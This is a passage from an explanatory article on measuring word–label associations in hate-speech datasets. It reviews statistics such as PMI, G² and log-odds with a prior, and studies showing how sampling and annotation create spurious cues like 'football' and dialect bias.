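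*Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) had already combined each word's PMI with the hateful label and its PMI with the non-hateful label into a "HATE score", using sentences from Stormfront. The highest-scoring words were insults and names of targeted groups.

### Fisher's exact test and false discoveries

Fisher's exact test calculates how often randomly shuffled labels would put at least as many hateful posts among the posts with the word as were observed. It keeps the number of posts with the word and the total number of hateful posts fixed, and doesn't use the normal distribution. For A the result is 0.0000099, almost the same as before.

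Researchers long thought the test too slow for large collections of text. In *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, Moore's analysis of more than 19 million pairs of English and French words took 67 minutes with the test and 57 minutes with an approximation.

Moore also shows that even an exact probability has to be judged against the number of word pairs compared. If an English word and a French word each appear only once in a set of 500,000 translated sentence pairs, the probability that they land in the same pair by chance is 0.000002. But there were about 391 million combinations of such words, so chance would produce about 780 matches. The data contained 19,312 matches, so about 4% of them were probably accidental.

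The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this kind of percentage, known as the false discovery rate. It sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and gives each a limit equal to its rank times the significance level, divided by the number of tests. It accepts every result up to the last one below its limit. With 20,000 tests and a level of 0.01, the twentieth-smallest probability has a limit of 0.00001, so A would pass if 19 other tests gave smaller probabilities.

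Bonferroni suits a list that should have almost no chance of containing even one false entry. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for a list that people will check by hand, because a few false entries do little harm there and a missed word may do more.

### The log-likelihood ratio

Dunning proposed another statistic that copes better with rare words. The log-likelihood ratio, or G², compares each of the four counts with the number expected if the word and the label were unrelated:

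G² = 2 × Σ observed × ln( observed / expected )

For B, the expected number of hateful posts is 40 and the observed number is 200. Adding up all four terms gives a G² of 440. G² is 63 for C and 23 for A.

The standard conversion turns A's G² into a probability of about 0.0000016, which is still too small, but by a factor of six instead of a million. Moore found the same pattern in translation data, where G² underestimated the number of accidental matches by up to a factor of eight, and concluded that there was little reason not to use the exact test.

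G² is also useful for ranking words. Moore points out that G² equals the mutual information between the word and the label, multiplied by twice the number of posts. Doubling every count therefore doubles G², so scores from datasets of different sizes can't be compared unless each is divided by its number of posts. G² also has no sign, so it does not distinguish words tied to hate from words tied to harmless posts. Word E scores 86, higher than word C.

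### Log-odds with a Dirichlet prior

Monroe and colleagues tried several measures on the Senate speeches, and most failed by favoring either very common words or obscure ones. When they ranked words by the difference in how often each party used them, the top word was "to" for Democrats and "the" for Republicans. Ranking by the odds ratio instead produced obscure words such as "Chinese" and "bankruptcy".

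They also criticised the usual fix for the first problem, which is to delete very common words, because it removes "her", a word that matters in a debate about abortion.

Their own method combines smoothing with a standard error. Let y₁ and y₂ be the number of times a word appears in hateful and harmless text, and N₁ and N₂ the total number of words in each. The method adds a pseudo-count α to both y₁ and y₂, based on how common the word is in a background collection. With α₀ as the sum of all the pseudo-counts, the score is δ/σ, where

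δ = ln [ (y₁ + α) / (N₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α) ] − ln [ (y₂ + α) / (N₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α) ]

σ² ≈ 1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α)

The name comes from the Dirichlet distribution, which represents the pseudo-counts mathematically as prior knowledge about word frequencies.

Suppose the hateful posts contain 15,000 words in total and the others 135,000, with no word repeated within a post. Adding 15,000 pseudo-counts in proportion to each word's overall frequency gives 0.5 to A, 40 to B and 200 to C. Their scores are then 2.7, 17.7 and 5.5. A word that appears in only one post, a harmless one, scores −0.2, much closer to zero than when every word received 100 pseudo-counts per label. Common words receive the most pseudo-counts, which keeps words like "the" from scoring high because of small differences between the labels.

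In the Senate speeches, dividing by the standard error was enough to rank words about babies higher for Republicans and words about women higher for Democrats, though some function words still ranked too high. The background frequencies are meant to lower the rank of those function words. *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016), which uses the method to compare male and female streamers, likewise describes it as better than PMI at finding real differences in common words without exaggerating chance variation in rare ones.

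Even a good ranking puts some words at the top when no word is really associated with the label. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports a search for words that separate annoying from legitimate uses of a rhetorical device in research papers. The search used this method to score between 3,475 and 3,948 words and phrases for each set of labels. "Intended" was among the words that appeared more often in annoying cases, but no word or phrase on any of the lists passed a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

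### Choosing a measure

The table compares the measures on the four invented words.

| Word | PMI | Odds ratio | z | G² | Log-odds with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 of 5 posts hateful) | 3.32 | undefined | 6.7 | 23 | 2.7 |
| B (200 of 400) | 2.32 | 11.0 | 26.7 | 440 | 17.7 |
| C (300 of 2,000) | 0.58 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 63 | 5.5 |
| E (0 of 400) | −∞ | 0 | −6.7 | 86 | −4.8 |

PMI and the odds ratio give high scores to words that appear almost only under one label, and many of those words are rare. The z-statistic, Fisher's test and G² depend on the amount of evidence, so they favour common words, even those only weakly associated with the label. The log-odds score also depends on evidence, but it gives lower scores to both very rare and very common words.

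A sensible way to build the list is to use a significance test to remove words whose association with the label could be due to chance, and then rank the rest by PMI or the odds ratio. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use a stricter rule and keep a pattern only if it passes Fisher's test with Benjamini–Hochberg correction, exceeds a minimum odds ratio, and meets both conditions again on held-out data.

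A short PMI list can miss identity terms. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, and none named any of the eight identity groups that annotators had marked. Identity terms also appear in many harmless comments, which probably kept their PMI below that of the insults.

### What single-word scores miss

Some words predict the label only in combination. Suppose "women" appears in 200 posts of the invented dataset and "kitchen" in another 200, with 20 posts containing both. If those 20 are hateful and the other posts containing either word are not, then 10% of the posts containing each word are hateful, and each word has a PMI of zero. The pair has the maximum PMI of 3.32.

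The same formulas can score word pairs and phrases, but there are far more of these than single words, and most are very rare. Dunning notes that most short phrases are rare even in millions of words of text. Scoring more candidates requires a stricter correction for multiple testing, which is harder to pass when each candidate appears in fewer posts.

Features other than words, such as a post's length, punctuation or use of capitals, can also predict the label. Putting all text in lower case, as Davidson and colleagues did, removes the capitals before anything is counted. Ravuru and Srivastava found that the frequency of second-person pronouns in CivilComments was associated with toxicity. A list of single words might include "you", but it would not show that the number of such pronouns matters.

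A topic can also spread across many words. If a dataset's hateful posts are mostly about football, then "offside", "pundit" and "midfielder" may each be too rare to pass a test, even though together they identify the topic reliably.

Friedman and colleagues tried to capture some of these patterns by having a program learn a grammar from the dataset. The program starts with 96 unnamed categories and learns, without seeing the labels, which words and phrases each category tends to produce. It then splits every sentence into a tree of nested phrases. The researchers computed the mutual information between each phrase and the labels, and grouped the highest-scoring phrases by category and by the label they mostly appeared with.

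The groups can reveal how someone built a dataset. In a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, "this movie" and "the film" predicted the label "subjective", while "his wife" and "his father" predicted "objective". The subjective sentences came from film reviews and the objective ones from plot summaries.

Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, applied the method to nine hate speech datasets and examined 180 patterns. Of these, 8.8% were absolute expressions such as "all the" and "any other", 7.2% were hashtags attached to insults, 6.7% were phrases about aggressive actions, such as "kill yourself", and 2.8% were in capitals. Most of the rest had no common theme. The patterns differed between datasets, whereas many identity terms had a high PMI in almost all of them.

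In HASOC, a dataset of social media posts, one group of phrases, including "Trump is" and "ban this world cup", appeared in 557 hateful posts and 19 others. Another, with phrases like "a 23 million waste" and "at the bottom", appeared in 253 hateful posts and no others. These counts are weaker evidence than they would be for a single word, because the method groups phrases by their most common label. A phrase that appears once, in a hateful post, therefore joins a hateful group and adds to its total. Phrases as specific as "a 23 million waste" probably appear only once or twice.

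Zhang and colleagues then tested whether classifiers used the patterns. For each pattern, they measured how much the predicted probability of the label fell without it in a classifier trained on the same dataset, then subtracted the average fall across classifiers trained on each of the nine datasets. Most differences were positive but below 0.2, and the researchers concluded that most of the patterns hardly affect predictions. A difference can also be small because all the classifiers rely on a pattern to a similar degree, so the test is better at detecting reliance specific to one dataset than reliance shared across classifiers.

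## Words that track labels because of how posts were collected

Explaining why a word predicts a label takes more than a measure of association. Wiegand and colleagues explained the case of "football" by examining how the dataset's builders had looked for abuse. They distinguish boosted random sampling from focused sampling. Boosted random sampling starts with a random sample and adds posts that are likely to be abusive. For the Wikipedia dataset, for example, the builders added comments by users blocked from the site for personal attacks. Focused sampling collects posts by chosen keywords, topics, pages or users, so the builders largely decide what the posts are about.

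### Two word lists from Twitter

Wiegand and colleagues compared the words with the highest PMI for abuse in two datasets. Founta and colleagues used boosted random sampling to collect one, while Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, used focused sampling to collect the other. Both datasets consist of tweets, so differences between platforms cannot explain the contrast between the two sets of words.

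| Rank | Founta tweets | Waseem and Hovy tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b\*tch | commentator |
| 2 | n\*ggas | comedian |
| 3 | motherf\*cker | football |
| 4 | f\*cking | announcer |
| 5 | n\*gga | pedophile |
| 6 | idiot | mankind |
| 7 | a\*shole | sexist |
| 8 | f\*ck | sport |
| 9 | f\*ckin | outlaw |
| 10 | p\*ssy | driver |

The Founta list consists of swear words, insults and two forms of a racial slur. Many Black Americans use "n\*gga" without hostility, so the word's rank may partly reflect how annotators reacted to it. Most words on the other list are harmless in themselves.

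Wiegand and colleagues found the same pattern in two other datasets built by focused sampling. In a set of 3,438 posts that Warner and Hirschberg published in 2012, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the most predictive words because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. Almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, although only 14.3% of all posts were abusive. This is a PMI of roughly 2.5 bits, out of a possible 2.8. In the other dataset, which consists of Facebook posts from pages chosen because their topics attract abuse, common Arabic names such as "Azan" and "Nahid" predicted the abusive label.

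### How "football" got into the data

Waseem and Hovy first searched Twitter by hand for slurs and other terms about minorities. From the results they picked recurring terms and a few prolific users. They then collected 136,052 tweets with 17 search queries and labelled 16,914 of them as racist, sexist or neither. One query was "MKR", for the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose viewers often attacked the female contestants. Others were "islam terrorism", "feminazi" and "gamergate". None of the 17 queries refers to football, sport or commentators.

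The football tweets probably entered the dataset through an account called "Yes, You're Sexist", which Wiegand and colleagues list as the source of 1,320 of the sexist tweets. HuffPost UK's *'Yes, You're Sexist' Twitter Account Kicks Misogyny In The Balls* describes an account of that name that tried to shame people who wrote "I'm not sexist, but..." by retweeting them. The most frequent words in the sexist tweets include "not", "sexist", "call" and "#notsexist", which fits this account.

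People who use such phrases often have women in football in mind. *Call me sexist, but* (Samory, Sen and colleagues, 2020) studied sexist tweets from several collections, and in one of its examples the writer wants girls barred from commentating on football. This explanation is still an inference, because neither Waseem and Hovy nor Wiegand and colleagues traced the football tweets to the people who wrote them.

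Waseem and Hovy expected their queries to bring in harmless tweets along with hateful ones. This often worked for the words in the queries. Wiegand and colleagues found that "gamergate" was tied to the harmless tweets, while "WomenAgainstFeminism" was tied to the abusive ones. But "football" was not a query, so no search brought in ordinary tweets about matches, and nearly all the football tweets in the dataset were there because they were sexist.

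Waseem and Hovy noticed part of the problem, remarking on a "sampling effect" because viewers of *My Kitchen Rules* had written many of the sexist tweets. "Kat", a contestant's name, was among the most frequent words in the sexist tweets and among their classifier's strongest signs of sexism. Klubička and Fernández later found the show's hashtag or account name in about 13.6% of the sexist tweets (*Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, 2018).

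### What happened without the words

Wiegand and colleagues ran their classifier on new tweets about football and sport, and also measured how much the words helped it within the dataset. From the 100 words with the highest PMI for abuse, they took the 25 they judged unrelated to abuse and deleted them from the training and test tweets. Macro F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Deleting the 17 query words instead lowered it to 76.3.

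A fall of almost six points is large for deleting only about 0.2% of the vocabulary. The full effect is probably larger, because the cut-off at 100 was arbitrary and more such words remained further down the list. However, deleting any 25 highly predictive words would lower the score somewhat, and Wiegand and colleagues did not report a comparison with, for example, 25 insults. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier used the topic words, but not how well the classifier would have done on a dataset without artefacts.

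### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Cross-dataset testing means training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on another. If the classifier relies on words tied to abuse only in its training data, it should do worse on the other dataset. Wiegand and colleagues ran this test for every pair of their six datasets, after merging all kinds of abuse into one label. The table gives macro F1, with each classifier's score on its own dataset in bold. The Razavi dataset contains 1,525 posts from various sources.

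| Trained on | Wikipedia | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem and Hovy | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (boosted random) | **88.2** | 85.8 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Founta (boosted random) | 84.7 | **87.3** | 70.1 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Razavi (boosted random) | 72.2 | 73.3 | **83.3** | 60.2 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Warner (focused) | 54.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 | **71.8** | 61.8 | 52.9 |
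| Waseem and Hovy (focused) | 61.2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 61.7 | **80.5** | 55.2 |
| Facebook (focused) | 69.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 59.2 | **70.4** |

The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets scored 80.5 on that dataset but between 53.0 and 61.7 on others. Wiegand and colleagues concluded that artefacts had caused the high score. Classifiers trained on the three boosted random samples did much better on one another's data, scoring between 70.1 and 85.8.

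The sampling method is only one possible reason for this. The three boosted random samples also contain the most explicit abuse, so their classifiers may transfer well because people swear in similar ways everywhere. The Facebook posts are a partial exception to the pattern. They came from focused sampling, but the classifier trained on them scored 69.3 on the Wikipedia comments, nearly as high as on its own dataset. Scores can also fall because two sets of annotators defined abuse differently, even if the classifier didn't rely on artefacts.

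### Thousands of posts from three accounts

The football tweets are one case of a wider problem with this dataset. Two accounts, "Yes, You're Sexist" and "Male Tears #4648", posted more than 70% of the sexist tweets. One account, "Vile Islam", posted 1,915 of the racist tweets, or 99% of them.

Klubička and Fernández found much the same when they downloaded the tweets in May 2017. The 1,942 racist tweets still available came from five users, while 523 users wrote the 3,126 sexist ones. They concluded that the racist tweets represented only what those five users posted, not racism on Twitter.

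With so few authors, one account's favourite words can reach the top of a word list. This may explain why "mankind" and "outlaw", which are odd words for a list about abuse, rank so high. A classifier can also learn an author's style and topics, even when the author's name is not part of its input.

Wiegand and colleagues point to 2018 systems by Qian and colleagues and by Mishra and colleagues that used information about who wrote each tweet as well as its text, and were tested only on this dataset. A rule that flags everything by "Vile Islam" would find almost all the racist tweets in this dataset and hardly any elsewhere. Arango, Pérez and Poblete, in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, likewise found that the almost perfect scores of leading systems held only within specific datasets.

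About 30% of the hateful tweets contain "RT", which marks a retweet, and Klubička and Fernández found that some users had quoted a hateful tweet to object to it. The dataset's largest source of tweets labelled sexist was the account "Yes, You're Sexist", which mainly quoted hateful tweets to campaign against sexism.

Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author. With a limit of 50, for instance, "Vile Islam" could have supplied at most 50 of the racist tweets. The limit would have left Waseem and Hovy with very few racist tweets, though, because their searches had found so few other authors.

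### Repeating the comparison within one source

The six datasets in the 2019 comparison differed in both source and sampling method. For example, the lowest score within a dataset was on Facebook posts collected by focused sampling, and either the platform or the sampling could have caused it. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) separated the two effects by applying both sampling methods to the same source.

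They drew samples of 20,000 posts each from the Wikipedia comments and from CivilComments, which has about 1.8 million comments. For boosted random sampling, they could draw posts at random because the Wikipedia dataset already included extra posts chosen as likely abuse, and CivilComments probably did too. For focused sampling, they drew only posts that contained words for contentious topics, such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". In CivilComments they also tried a single topic word, "Trump". They then trained and tested a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, on each sample. The macro F1 scores below are averages of the F1 scores they report for each label.

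| Source | Sampling | Abusive posts | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random | 9.5% | 81.4 |
| Wikipedia | Many topics | 6.2% | 74.8 |
| CivilComments | Random | 8.1% | 64.9 |
| CivilComments | Many topics | 9.3% | 62.2 |
| CivilComments | "Trump" only | 13.6% | 66.3 |

Sampling by many topics lowered macro F1 by 6.6 points in the Wikipedia comments and 2.7 points in CivilComments. The two sources differed by much more, 16.4 points under random sampling. That is almost as large as the 17.8-point gap between the Wikipedia comments and the Facebook posts in the 2019 comparison, so a gap of that size can arise without focused sampling.

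Razo and Kübler also questioned whether focused sampling brings in more implicit abuse. Wiegand and colleagues had measured explicit abuse with a lexicon of almost 3,000 words. In a random sample of Wikipedia comments, Razo and Kübler found words from this lexicon in 91% of the abusive comments but also in 77% of the non-abusive ones. They had three native speakers check a smaller version of the lexicon, which contained words like "aloof" and "gossip", and kept 151 words. By this stricter measure, 64% of the abusive Wikipedia comments were explicit under random sampling and 65% under focused sampling. In CivilComments, the share was 32% under random sampling and 39% under focused sampling.

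These results weaken the claim that focused sampling makes datasets harder or their abuse more implicit, but not the finding about "football", because Razo and Kübler did not rank the words or test their classifiers on other data. Their samples also could not have tied a single search word to abuse in the same way. Every post in the "Trump" sample contains "Trump", so the word's PMI with both labels is zero. "Football" became an artefact because the tweets that brought it into the dataset were almost all abusive. A dataset builder who searches by topic can partly avoid this by keeping the harmless posts that the search returns, but words that were not part of the search can still become artefacts.

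### Platforms and news events

Where and when posts are collected can tie words to a label, even without a keyword search. The retweet marker "RT" ranked high on Ramponi and Tonelli's list for Twitter, but it would be of little use in classifying Facebook posts.

In Razo and Kübler's samples from CivilComments, 13.6% of the "Trump" posts were abusive, compared with 8.1% of the randomly sampled posts. These figures give "Trump" a PMI of roughly 0.75 bits. The dataset covers 2015 to 2017, when Donald Trump first ran for president and took office. The association may reflect how people really argued in those years, but a classifier that learned it could wrongly flag calmer discussions of Trump from another period.

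*Anatomy of Data Repositories for the Analysis and Detection of Toxicity* (Moreira, Gibrim and colleagues, 2026) compares six datasets in Brazilian Portuguese. One consists of comments on the Instagram accounts of six politicians, and "Brasil", "Lula" and "presidente" were among the most frequent words in its offensive comments. Harmless comments on a politician's account probably use these words too, so frequency alone does not make them lexical cues.

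Another of their examples is "p\*ta", a vulgar word for a prostitute that Brazilians also use to mean roughly "a hell of a". In two of the Twitter datasets, the word often appeared in posts labelled harmless. In OLID-BR, which consists mostly of YouTube comments, almost every post containing it was labelled toxic. Moreira and colleagues suggest that the OLID-BR annotators treated explicit profanity as toxic however people used it.

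### Which Portuguese datasets transferred best

Moreira and colleagues then trained a standard classifier on each dataset and tested it on the other five. They used a Portuguese version of BERT to turn each post into a list of numbers, which served as the classifier's input. The last column of the table gives each classifier's average macro F1 on the other five datasets.

| Trained on | Source | Toxic posts | Macro F1, own data | Average elsewhere |
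|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToLD-BR | Twitter, searches about minorities | 31% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Fortuna | Twitter, searches for hate terms | 32% | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| HateBRXplain | Instagram, politicians' accounts | 50% | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| OffComBR3 | News site comments | 20% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| TuPy | Twitter, various topics | 10% | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| OLID-BR | Mostly YouTube, contentious topics | 85% | 0.54 | 0.36 |

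The classifier trained on ToLD-BR transferred best to other datasets, although ToLD-BR's builders had searched for posts by keyword. Moreira and colleagues credit the dataset's broad vocabulary, which includes both general profanity and slurs against groups. The classifier trained on OLID-BR did worst, even though the two datasets used similar categories of offensive words and had about 55% of their distinct words in common, a typical figure for the social media datasets. Moreira and colleagues attribute this to OLID-BR's labels, since a classifier that has learned to treat all profanity as toxic will flag a lot of harmless slang in other datasets.

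The base rates may also explain why OLID-BR transferred poorly. Because 85% of its posts are labelled toxic, a classifier trained on it learns to flag most posts, which works badly on a dataset like TuPy, where 10% are toxic. Even on OLID-BR itself, the classifier's macro F1 was only 0.54, not far above the 0.46 from flagging every post. The high base rate also makes the evidence about "p\*ta" harder to interpret, because 85% of the posts containing a word unrelated to the label would still be labelled toxic. TuPy, which has the lowest base rate, transferred second worst. With only six datasets, the study cannot separate the effects of vocabulary, labelling and base rate.

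### Collecting with a single phrase or sentence pattern

Dataset builders looking for implicit abuse cannot find it by searching for slurs, so some search for a phrase instead. Samory and colleagues collected tweets containing "call me sexist, but" and deleted the phrase before annotators saw the tweets, because in a pilot study it had made annotators more likely to judge the rest of the tweet sexist. Annotators labelled 773 of the 1,280 tweets sexist.

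For a dataset published in 2022, Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer searched for tweets in which "women", "Jews", "Muslims", "gay people" or "lesbians" was the subject of a negative verb, as in "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms". Every tweet in the dataset names a group, hateful or not, so the mention of a group alone cannot predict the label. A classifier has to learn from the rest of the sentence, but all its training examples follow the same grammatical pattern.

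To find out whether this matters, Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, trained three older types of classifier on these tweets. They took implicitly abusive tweets with more varied sentences from another collection, relabelled them for hate against identity groups, and tested the classifiers on them. Macro F1 fell from 70.6–74.3 on the original data to 51.3–58.6 on the new tweets.

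Parent and colleagues checked two other explanations. The non-hateful tweets in the new test set were mostly other kinds of abuse, which might have caused classification errors. But replacing them with harmless tweets lowered two of the three scores further and raised the third by only about a point. The new tweets also attacked a wider range of groups. Even on hateful tweets about the groups in the training data, the best classifier scored 65.3, well below its 73.6 on the original data.

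Adding a fifth of the new tweets to the training data raised the scores to between 64.5 and 71.4. Parent and colleagues took this as confirmation that the sentence pattern had caused the drop. The higher scores show that the new tweets were not inherently too hard to classify, but training on them would help with any difference between the datasets, including differences in topic and labelling. Parent and colleagues note that different annotators labelled the datasets, probably using different definitions. A cleaner test would have the same annotators label two sets of tweets about the same groups, one with the pattern and one without.

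### Collecting without a keyword list

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* adapts a method called pooling from research on search engines. Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues started from a large random sample of tweets. To choose which ones people should label, they trained five types of classifier on each of five earlier datasets. A tweet entered the pool if any classifier gave it a high enough score for hate, and annotators labelled a random selection from the pool.

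About 14% of the selected tweets were hateful, a far higher rate than random sampling would give. The tweets came from 9,534 users, only seven of whom contributed more than two. For every 100 hateful tweets containing a word from a list of known hate words, the dataset had 14.6 without one, compared with 10.4 in the Founta tweets.

Rahman and colleagues put this figure at zero for the Waseem and Hovy tweets, arguing that a keyword search finds only tweets with known hate words. That seems wrong, because the search term "MKR" is not a hate word, and Wiegand and colleagues found no abusive word in more than half of that dataset's abusive tweets.

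Pooling still depends on older datasets, and the five that Rahman and colleagues used include the Waseem and Hovy tweets. Some of their classifiers may therefore have picked out harmless tweets about football. This could help, because annotators would label those tweets as not hateful, which would weaken the link between "football" and hate in the new dataset. The greater risk is that annotators never see hateful tweets that every classifier misses. Hate without familiar words is easy to miss. When Rahman and colleagues trained BERT on the new dataset, it detected 65 of the 119 hateful test tweets with a known hate word, but only 4 of the 15 without one.

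Active learning does not need older datasets. A classifier learns from a few labelled posts, annotators label the posts it scores as most likely to be hateful, and the classifier then learns from those too. In a simulation by Rahman and colleagues that began with five hateful and five harmless tweets, this method found about 80% of the hateful tweets in their dataset after half of the labelling. The simulation used only tweets that pooling had already selected, so it does not show how well the method would work on a raw sample. With so few examples to start from, the classifier might also keep selecting posts with the same vocabulary.

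Razo and Kübler report that Van Rosendaal, Caselli and Nissim proposed looking for controversy instead, by collecting Twitter posts with the most frequent hashtags of a period and Reddit posts with similar numbers of votes for and against. Popular hashtags would still tie a dataset to the news of the day. With votes, the dataset's builder does not have to choose any words or topics.

Purely random sampling avoids all these choices, but it yields too few hateful posts for a useful word list. Tonneau and colleagues found 114 hateful tweets in English, so a word used in one of every 20 would appear in only about six of them.

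## Words that track labels because of how posts were labelled

A dataset collected without search terms can still contain artefacts, because annotators may react to a word instead of what the post means. Most annotators see only the text of a post, not the conversation around it or who wrote it, so they often cannot tell an insult from banter between friends.

Members of some groups also use reclaimed slurs among themselves without hostility. *Hidden behind the obvious* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2022) quotes a tweet from the Founta dataset whose author uses a racial slur this way while celebrating having left bad company. The annotators labelled the tweet hateful, probably because they took the slur as decisive.

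Annotators can label a word hateful even when it has no hateful meaning in its sentence. *Not Just Who or What* (Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues, 2025) analysed a dataset in which annotators judged whether a particular word was hateful in context. One annotator labelled "napoleon" hateful in a sentence where a woman "attacked her napoleon", which is a pastry.

Annotation instructions can strengthen or weaken the association between a word and a label. The definition of offensive posts in OLID, an English Twitter dataset, included any post with profanity, so one swear word was enough for a post to be labelled offensive. Davidson and colleagues told their annotators not to judge by words alone. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) seem to have pointed out known slurs to their annotators, since they write in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* that tagging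 slurs in a classifier's input gave it information comparable to what the annotators had.

### African American English and the "offensive" label

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied a dialect instead of single words. They used other researchers' model, trained on 60 million tweets with locations and on US census data, to estimate from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English. In Davidson and colleagues' dataset, this estimate correlated at 0.42 with the "offensive" label. In the Founta dataset, it correlated at 0.36 with "abusive" and 0.14 with "hateful".

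One word accounted for most of the correlation with "hateful", which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when Sap and colleagues left out tweets containing "n\*gga" or "n\*ggas". Leaving them out slightly raised the correlation with "abusive". No other single word explained much of any correlation.

Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The one trained on Davidson and colleagues' data flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Similarly, in 2018 Perspective gave "What's up, bro!" a toxicity score of 7% and "Wussup, n\*gga!" a score of 90%.

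The way the tweets were collected may also have contributed to the correlations, so they do not show that the annotators were at fault. Davidson and colleagues searched for tweets using terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech terms. If most of the African American English tweets they found contained swear words or slurs, the dialect would correlate with "offensive" even if every label were right. Sap and colleagues found that the search had clearly affected a simple word-based classifier, which treated "bird", "charlie" and "yankees" as evidence against hate speech. All three words are on the Hatebase list but are usually harmless.

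### Telling annotators about the author

To test the annotators, Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of crowdworkers label the same 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw the tweet and the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. For each tweet, five workers in each group said whether it was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

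| What the workers saw | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The tweets were the same, so how they were collected cannot explain these differences. Both kinds of information made workers less likely to say that a tweet could offend anyone. Only the information about race had a statistically significant effect on whether workers said a tweet offended them personally.

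However, both informed groups were also told that "n\*gga" and the suffix "-a\*s" are considered harmless in African American English or when Black people use them. Some workers may have just followed this advice, so the experiment does not show how information about dialect or race would affect labels on its own. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues note that a wish not to seem prejudiced may have influenced their answers.

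### Profanity and slurs in three datasets

Yin and Zubiaga studied how closely labels follow offensive words in general. They searched three Twitter datasets (Founta, Davidson and AbuseEval, a relabelled version of OLID) for 1,532 slurs from Hatebase and 298 swear words from another list. They grouped the labels into "abuse" (including hate speech), "offensive" and "normal". The percentages and odds ratios below come from their counts, with "abuse" and "offensive" combined.

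| Dataset | Tweets with a listed word | Abusive or offensive, with a listed word | Abusive or offensive, without one | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | 32% | 83% | 8% | 53 |
| Davidson | 99% | 84% | 22% | 18 |
| AbuseEval | 15% | 72% | 26% | 7 |

Yin and Zubiaga concluded that the labels depended on the listed words most in Founta (chi-squared statistic 57,343), less in AbuseEval (1,831) and least in Davidson (619). They attributed the Davidson result partly to the instruction that annotators should not judge by words alone.

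The odds ratios do not support that explanation, since they put AbuseEval last. Like G², chi-squared grows with the size of the dataset, and it stays low when almost every tweet contains a listed word. In the Davidson data, 99% of tweets contain one because the builders searched for tweets with the same Hatebase list. The low chi-squared is at least partly a result of how the tweets were collected. In addition, some of the "slurs" in harmless Davidson tweets are words like "bird".

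Founta ranks first on both measures. Yin and Zubiaga attribute this to the labelling process, which began with brief, overlapping definitions and left crowdworkers free to interpret them. They may be right, but most of the dataset is a random sample of everyday tweets, few of which contain slurs or swear words. Careful annotators would probably also have found most of this sample harmless, so the counts alone cannot show how much the crowdworkers relied on such words.

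In both the Founta and Davidson data, slurs about ethnicity were more common in tweets labelled hateful than in those labelled merely offensive, while slurs about gender were more common in the offensive tweets. Davidson and colleagues had already noticed this pattern in their own data.

### Differences between groups of annotators

If labels partly reflect how annotators react to words, the words that predict a label may differ between annotators with different backgrounds. Researchers can check this with the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Kennedy and colleagues built from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit comments. It keeps each annotator's answers separate and records details about the annotators, such as race and sexual orientation.

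Ramponi and colleagues used it to demonstrate Variationist. They kept only the labels that marked a comment as hateful, then scored how strongly words were tied to those labels in each group of annotators. "Gay" was more indicative of hate for straight annotators than for bisexual or gay ones. "N\*ggas" was less indicative for Black annotators than for most other groups, including white and Asian annotators. Ramponi and colleagues suggest that straight annotators may sometimes use "gay" as a shortcut when labelling, while others are more alert to how people use the word.

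Keeping only the hateful labels makes this hard to confirm. Suppose two groups see the same 100 comments containing "gay", and both label the same 30 hateful. If one group labels 1,000 comments hateful in total and the other labels 1,500, comments with "gay" make up 3% of the first group's hateful labels and 2% of the second's, even though the groups agreed on all 100. The share of comments containing "gay" that each group labelled hateful would be a more direct measure, but calculating it requires the harmless labels too.

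The groups may also have seen different comments. Kennedy and colleagues distributed comments to annotators at random, so large groups should have seen a similar mix, but small groups could still have seen different mixes by chance. Over 80% of the annotators were white and 85% were straight (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022, *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*), so the scores for other groups are based on far fewer labels.

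Many comments also have too few labels for a comparison within the same comment. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* lists 135,556 sets of answers for 39,565 comments in the public version, or about 3.4 per comment. The exception is a reference set of 70 comments chosen to illustrate different degrees of hate or support. Each annotator received six of them, so hundreds of people from different groups judged each one. These comments would allow a much cleaner comparison, but only for the few words they contain.

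### A 2026 study of annotators' race

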